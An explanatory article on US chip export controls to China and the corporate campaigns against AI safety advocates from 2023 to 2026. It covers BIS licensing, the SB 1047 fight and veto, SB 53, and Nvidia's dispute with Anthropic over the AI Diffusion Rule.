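# Industry campaigns against AI safety advocates and chip export-control proponents, 2023–2026

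## Chip export controls, AI safety advocates and their corporate opponents

Since 2023, technology companies, investors and groups they fund have campaigned in the United States against AI safety advocates and proponents of chip export controls. AI safety advocates want rules or research to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Export-control proponents want the government to limit exports of advanced computer chips to China, usually because they expect the chips to benefit the Chinese military. Opponents have called people in both groups "doomers", a dismissive word for those who think AI could cause a catastrophe, though many export-control proponents don't think this. The companies are also divided among themselves. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has fought limits that Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic supported. The safety groups have wealthy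 backers too.

### Why AI depends on advanced chips

Today's AI systems consist of very large sets of numbers. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting its numbers as it processes text, images or other data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which runs fastest on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Engineers first made GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Running a trained system for users, called inference, also takes GPUs. The largest systems need many thousands of them in one data centre, where the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip.

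Nvidia designs its chips in California, and factories in Taiwan make them with machines from a handful of suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML. US export rules apply even to foreign-made goods with more than a small share of American content, and to certain chips that foreign factories produce with American tools or software. China has its own AI chips, chiefly from Huawei, but some experts see a chokepoint in the fast memory that sits beside the processor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

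### How a chip export licence works

A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to ship an advanced chip to China. BIS controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each product a classification number and a reason for control. Exporters use that entry, along with the destination, the buyer and the intended use, to determine whether they need a licence. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms that it considers a security concern, and a sale to one of them can require a licence even for goods that other buyers can get without one.

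*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes the timetable for reviewing export license applications. BIS has nine days to decide an application, return it, ask for more information or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee, whom the commerce secretary selects, makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The agencies have 90 days to complete their part of the process, although requests for information can pause the count, and the president has no deadline.

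BIS sets the standard of review for top-end chip applications in advance, and that standard decides most of them. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS rejects an application unless the applicant can show a reason for an exception, which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each sale on its facts. BIS can switch between the two by issuing a rule, and a switch can open or close a market worth billions of dollars.

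The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first sweeping rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022, under President Biden. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) argued that China used such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. The rules put high-performance chips on the Control List and required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. They also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese-owned factories above a set technical level and reviewed those for multinationals' factories in China case by case.

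The export limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its barred chips with slower links. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600 in the original chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s to train a language model.

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that link speed would no longer count in deciding which chips were restricted, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by lowering it. BIS kept the old performance limit and added a second one for "performance density", roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, which made it harder to combine many small chips to reach a restricted level of computing power. Exporters of chips just under the limits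 had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The new rules also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so that Chinese firms could not buy through foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory, making it suitable for inference.

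Two ways around the rules remained. One was diversion, the transfer of legally sold chips to buyers barred from having them. The other was remote access, which was legal because the controls governed where a chip went, not who used it. A firm in Shenzhen could log in to Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The Commerce Department did not begin to restrict such use until November 2026.

President Trump's administration has used the same powers to loosen controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip more powerful than the H20, and the following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions listed in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), an applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production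 capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data cited in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Approval does not guarantee delivery, and Nvidia reported in an August filing that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales.

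### What Congress can do

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress delegated much of that power to the president in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, but Congress can revoke the delegation or attach conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cites a bill that would require Congress to approve each licence to export certain chips to China by joint resolution.

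The courts are a weak check by comparison. Trump's H200 arrangement includes a 25 per cent payment to the government, collected as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. The 2018 law forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the tariff breaks that ban. But the chipmakers have little reason to sue, since they could lose their licences if they won, and it is unclear who else would have the right to. In practice, the president is limited only by what Congress is willing to enact.

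Because enacting any law is hard, lawmakers try to attach other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The House and Senate write separate versions, which negotiators then reconcile. A measure from outside the defence committees needs the consent of party leaders and of the chairs of the committees with jurisdiction over it. The White House usually lobbies for final changes during these negotiations, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Negotiators can drop a provision without a recorded vote on it, as they did in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in purchasing advanced chips. Chip measures were again before them in December 2026. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council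 on Foreign Relations, wants separate up-or-down votes on chip bills so that each member has to take a position.

### Safety advocates and export-control proponents

Among the safety advocates, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is the most concerned with catastrophe. In 2023 it organised a statement, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group co-founded by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies on a wider range of AI rules. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against biased algorithms and later took up state laws on the most powerful AI systems.

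The export-control proponents are mostly politicians and security specialists. In the Senate they include Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. In the House they include two Republican committee chairs, Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China. Much of the technical argument comes from analysts such as McGuire and Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Defense Department and now runs a research firm. Allen told NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars had reached China and that some were at military research organisations.

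People can support chip export controls without believing that AI might escape human control. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared chip sales to China with "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Someone who argues for controls in order to win a race with China may well want American companies to build faster and with fewer rules. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to speed up American AI and also called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries. In June 2026, David Feith argued in congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute that the administration had not lived up to the plan.

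Still, some AI safety advocates support chip export controls because a longer American lead would give developers time to be careful without falling behind China. In September 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote to Congress asking it to keep the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill, but it argued from national strength, saying that Chinese buyers compete for scarce hardware the United States needs at home. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, co-founded a group in 2026 that campaigns for both AI regulation and export restrictions. Anthropic also supports both.

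The two camps also share a funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose members work to reduce AI risk. It has supported the Center for AI Safety and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers did early work on chip controls. The shared funding does not show that the two camps act on instructions, and it does not explain the votes of Banks or Mast.

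### Where the companies stand

Nvidia has the most direct stake in China. It took in $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, though it had told investors to expect nothing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepts some limits for security reasons but argues that a total ban would push China to build a stronger chip industry of its own, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*.

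Microsoft broke with Nvidia in 2025 by endorsing the GAIN AI Act, and Amazon joined it. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* called this a rare public split between the chipmaker and two of its largest customers. Both companies stood to benefit because the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers, as The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* also notes. Other chip limits could cost Microsoft money. Tracking requirements or tighter export rules could hinder its and OpenAI's efforts to build data centres overseas, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times ran as *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

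Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, has focused its political spending on domestic AI regulation. It is a main backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the firm's Collin McCune justified the effort on grounds that a China hawk could share, saying that bad policy risked America's economic strength and national security.

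OpenAI has called publicly for federal safety rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote to congressional leaders in May 2026 describing computing power as a matter of national security. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the political group Leading the Future. OpenAI said in June 2026 that the gift was personal, that it neither directs the group nor has insight into its operations, and that no outside political group speaks for it. Brockman has written that being pro-AI does not mean being against regulation, but critics quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) regard such statements as lip service. The New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of a pledge for another $25 million. Leading the Future declined to comment.

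Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes the other side in both disputes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that chip sales would boost China's own industry. The company has also given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes preemption, the proposal to have federal law override state AI laws. Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip limits because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Its opponents accuse it of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules that would burden smaller rivals more than itself.

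### Four channels and what the law makes public

These campaigns can use registered lobbying, public statements, election spending and undisclosed promotion. US law requires regular filings on lobbying and election spending, but almost none on public statements or undisclosed promotion.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists and firms that lobby for clients must register and report every quarter. A report gives the total spent or earned, the lobbyists' names, the issues and usually the bill numbers, and whether the lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies. It does not have to name the officials they met or state which side they argued. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register, which exempts most chief executives who meet with a president. The act also does not cover campaigns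 that urge the public to write to Congress. In December 2026 Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his GAIN AI Act. Filings can confirm a company's quarterly total and its lobbyists, but they do not show how much was spent on each bill.

Public statements require no filing. Securities law forbids listed companies to mislead investors, and lying to Congress is a crime. A House rule also calls for outside witnesses to declare federal grants and payments from foreign governments. But think tanks need not disclose their corporate donors when their experts testify or write articles. Public statements do leave a record. When Huang told senators that he did not recall calling the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" to the United States, reporters could point to the day he had said it to them.

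A super PAC must report to the Federal Election Commission the name of everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. These reports show that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave the super PAC Leading the Future a combined $50 million. A dark-money group, a nonprofit that spends on politics, generally does not have to name its donors publicly. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. A dark-money group must report advertisements that urge a vote for or against a candidate, but usually not ones that ask Congress to pass a law. Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has run social media advertisements for a single national AI standard in place of state laws.

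Undisclosed promotion includes payments to social media personalities who present a sponsor's message as their own opinion, and the use of sockpuppets, which are fake accounts that pose as independent people. The Federal Trade Commission expects people to disclose when a company pays them to recommend a product. A post that attacks a bill or a think tank does not recommend a product, and no general federal rule requires the person who posts it to reveal a sponsor. A political committee that pays an influencer for a post about a candidate must report the payment, but federal rules do not require the influencer to label the post. Platforms ban many fake accounts under their own terms and decide whether to publish what they find.

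## The doomer label and the SB 1047 fight, 2023–2024

### From in-joke to political label

Before people applied it to AI, "doomer" was internet slang for someone who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down civilisation. By the early 2020s, researchers and programmers around San Francisco were using it for one another, often in jest, alongside "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The label fitted some of them, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s and argued in March 2023 that everyone would die unless the world halted large training runs.

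Effective accelerationists turned "doomer" into an insult. Their movement, known as "e/acc", began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter users who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible and called people who disagreed doomers or "decels". In December 2023 Forbes identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The movement was small and much of its output was jokes, but it had influential supporters. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their profiles. Their two organisations later led the campaign against California's AI safety bill.

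In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen divided people who wanted AI rules into "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stood to profit from regulation as smugglers had profited from Prohibition. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, posted on 16 October 2023, went further and listed enemies including existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety. He called these bad ideas, not bad people, though trust and safety is also the name of the departments that moderate content at technology companies. He also argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto, names enemies including ESG, trust and safety* called the list a marked escalation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies who also considers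 himself a techno-optimist, replied in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that optimists should work for a good future instead of declaring it inevitable.

The doomer label reached a wider public in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Much of the press described the episode as a battle between doomers and accelerationists, although the board said it had fired Altman because he had not been candid with it. In 2025 Nvidia used the label against proponents of chip export controls.

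### The fellows and their funder

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year posts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI.

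Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the network wanted a licensing system that only a few rich firms could satisfy. The New American, a conservative magazine, repeated her remarks in its retelling of the story, *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the foundation had any say in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows.

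Federal law permits a nonprofit to pay fellows this way. The reporting established who paid the fellows, but not that Open Philanthropy gave any of them instructions. Stretton's objection applies even without instructions, since a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it.

The evidence of influence is more direct at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose president, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Think tanks routinely supply analysis to officials, though, and Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund AI fellows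 in Senate offices, through a scientific association.

### The case against the safety advocates

Much of the critics' case came from people with no stake in the industry. In a letter published in August 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that California's bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing ones such as deepfakes and discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In another letter, the committee's Democrats cited a statistical analysis that attributed many of the apparent sudden jumps in language models' abilities to how researchers scored the tests. This weakens the argument that dangerous abilities will appear without warning, but not the argument that abilities will keep growing.

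Critics also argued that rules would entrench the largest firms. Many start-ups can't afford to train a large model, so they adapt open models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that might be liable for what strangers do with its model has a reason not to release it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* gave Meta as the likely example. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source developers EleutherAI and Hugging Face, shared the bill's aim of safe development but feared it would have this effect.

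The complaint about donors adds to the other two. If one foundation funds congressional staff, think tanks and lobbying groups, lawmakers may mistake a single network's views for a consensus among independent experts.

Advocates answered that their case did not depend on rogue machines. Nathan Calvin, a policy lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Action Fund, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, because AI might help hackers attack infrastructure or help someone design a biological weapon. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, noted that the large developers had already promised the White House they would test for such dangers. Against the charge that the bill would entrench large companies, advocates could point out that its duties fell on the most expensive models and that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed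 it. They had less to say about open models, since a duty to prevent misuse is harder to meet once a developer has given up control.

### What SB 1047 required

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors, as California calls the outside groups that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action.

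In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by adapting a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations by July 2024.

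Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and publish a redacted safety plan. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model carried out with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

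The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and it barred them from punishing whistleblowers. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30 per cent for later violations.

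### The campaign

Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives and a warning that the bill would let China take the lead in AI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. About 140 start-ups signed a letter organised by Y Combinator, arguing that people who misuse a model should be responsible, not its developer, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

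Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to duties on open-source providers that he considered unrealistic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google wrote that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill in August, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that such rules should be left to the federal government. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who is hostile to the campaign, wrote in *Lies and deception* that OpenAI's letter contained few arguments about the bill itself and relied on the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress.

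Some of the bill's supporters also had interests in the industry. Supporters included Anthropic, the Los Angeles Times editorial board and Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops large models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Anthropic backed the bill only in August, when its chief executive wrote to the governor that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, endorsed it. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter in favour, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

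### Could developers have gone to jail?

The campaign's most alarming claim came from Y Combinator's letter, which warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim had some basis in the bill's text at that stage. The June version, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required a senior executive to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent them.

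On 1 July, Wiener (2024) called the claim "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He explained that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not qualify. Y Combinator's sentence was wrong, because an executive who failed to foresee a misuse and said so honestly would have committed no crime.

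Andreessen Horowitz had made the narrower claim that the bill created criminal liability "in some cases". That was accurate for the June text, and Wiener accepted that people who intentionally lied to the government could be liable. In its 2 August reply, a16z (2024) agreed that perjury requires purposeful conduct but argued that executives would have to swear to judgements about uncertain risks. It said their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative and cost start-ups more than large firms. This is a reasonable objection to certifying forecasts under oath, but it doesn't support the claim about jail for failing to foresee misuse.

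*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published by Brookings, a think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows, reached a similar conclusion. It noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and that conviction requires proof that the defendant knew the statement was false. It also acknowledged a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August, and the bill passed with only civil remedies.

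On some other points, Andreessen Horowitz described the June text more accurately than Wiener did. Wiener insisted that the shutdown rule applied only to models within a developer's control, but the definition applied that limit to modified copies and not to the original model. He also wrote that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million, but the clause on adapted models set no minimum cost. He argued that the bill applied only to companies doing business in California, but its definition of a developer contained no such condition, even in the final version. Andreessen Horowitz was wrong, however, that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, because a firm became a "developer" only if it used a very large amount of computing power.

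### Objections to the bill and attacks on its backers

Objections to particular clauses often led to changes. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, pointed out that developers could claim an exemption only by judging a model's dangers before training it, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly privacy committee then removed the exemption. Meta's complaint about missing standards and Mozilla's about open models also concerned the bill's effects, so lawmakers could weigh them without considering who supported the bill.

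Other attacks concerned motive. From the New World, a newsletter that promoted events under the name "AI Bloomers", a play on doomers, wrote that the bill would "intentionally destroy" start-ups and open-source AI. That claim has no support in the bill's text and is hard to reconcile with its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to help researchers and start-ups. Other opponents claimed that the state would jail people for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research", which Brookings quoted as the extreme example. The bill's backers could also be harsh. Wiener accused Y Combinator of a "scare tactic", and Lovely accused the opponents of lying. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

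### Amendments, votes and veto

The Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May. The amendments of 15 August, which Calvin listed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, removed much of what opponents had attacked. Wiener dropped a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main duties to an existing one. He required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. He also added the $10 million minimum for adapted models and limited the shutdown rule to models the developer controls.

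At Anthropic's request, Wiener also agreed that the attorney general could sue over poor safety practices only once harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings judged that this significantly reduced the bill's protective power.

The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 on 28 August, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval 29–9 the next day. Other published tallies differ. The Los Angeles Times, for example, reported the Assembly vote as 41–9.

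Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, not by how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while strict standards would apply to even the most basic functions of a large system. The industry had mostly complained that the bill covered too much, whereas Newsom first objected that it covered too little. He did not mention jail or the sponsors' funding, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

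Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise the state. The group included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Its 2025 report recommended that the state require more transparency from developers, which gave Wiener a basis for a second bill.

### What survived in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but placed the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk and revives the plan for CalCompute.

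SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, yearly audits, ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and checks on cluster customers. It also dropped the provision that let the attorney general sue for damages when a developer's lack of care led to a catastrophe. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a 2025 interview, suggested that SB 53 may have been more popular because it asked companies for reports, while SB 1047 would have made them liable. Lawmakers softened SB 53 further with late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

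Anthropic, unions and safety groups supported SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had also fought SB 1047, opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some of California's AI bills might unconstitutionally interfere with interstate commerce, an argument it had already made against SB 1047. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply with federal standards instead, but Congress had not enacted any.

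## The argument over selling chips to China, January–August 2025

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Nvidia usually left public arguments about policy to trade associations until January 2025, when the Biden administration extended chip controls from China to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Rule) on 13 January, a week before Biden left office. Officials feared that Chinese organisations were renting chips in overseas data centres or buying them through shell companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). BIS already required licences for sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, but each deal took months to negotiate.

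The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without restriction. China, Russia and other adversaries remained barred. Every other country, including India, Israel and Poland, could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Companies in those countries could get more by accepting security checks and promising not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. The big American cloud companies could apply for blanket permission to build data centres in most countries, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

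Nvidia had a lot to lose from the Biden administration's new export rule on AI chips, since it earned more from chip sales abroad than at home and got 17 per cent of its revenue from China (Fortune, 2025). On the day of the announcement, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" in a company statement and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. He also praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to a return to its policies. Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, described this as a departure for a company that had spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, called the rule the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry.

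Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs, but its country caps concerned chips for data centres. He also objected that officials had drafted it in secret, although Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had lobbied against it. The companies' better argument was that countries facing a cap might turn to Huawei. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* also predicted harm to the United States, so the criticism did not come only from firms with sales to lose. Biden's officials replied that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips. They doubted that China would export many chips while it was still smuggling in foreign ones.

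The rule had supporters in both parties. The House select committee on China urged the administration to go ahead with it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, jointly praised its approach in the Wall Street Journal.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told staff not to enforce it. The same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

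BIS promised to replace the Diffusion Rule but has not done so. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The department had not formally repealed the Diffusion Rule by May 2026, when GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

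### Baby bumps and lobsters

Two weeks before the withdrawal, Anthropic had asked the Commerce Department to keep the Diffusion Rule and tighten it. The rule let buyers in middle-tier countries order the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence. The H100 was a leading Nvidia chip that the United States barred from China. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could place many orders just below the existing one. It also asked for more enforcement funding, and for larger allowances for middle-tier countries that secured their data centres and signed agreements to prevent smuggling.

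Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), its public summary of 30 April, warned that smuggling was a major threat. It cited cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars and also mentioned smugglers "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Nvidia's reply that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". An Anthropic spokesperson stood by the submission and said that shell companies and smuggling were a well-documented problem.

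Both incidents happened, but neither involved AI chips. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traced the baby bump to a 2022 news story. In November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau with 202 processors and nine smartphones under a false belly, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* identified the processors as Intel Alder Lake models, which are made for personal computers.

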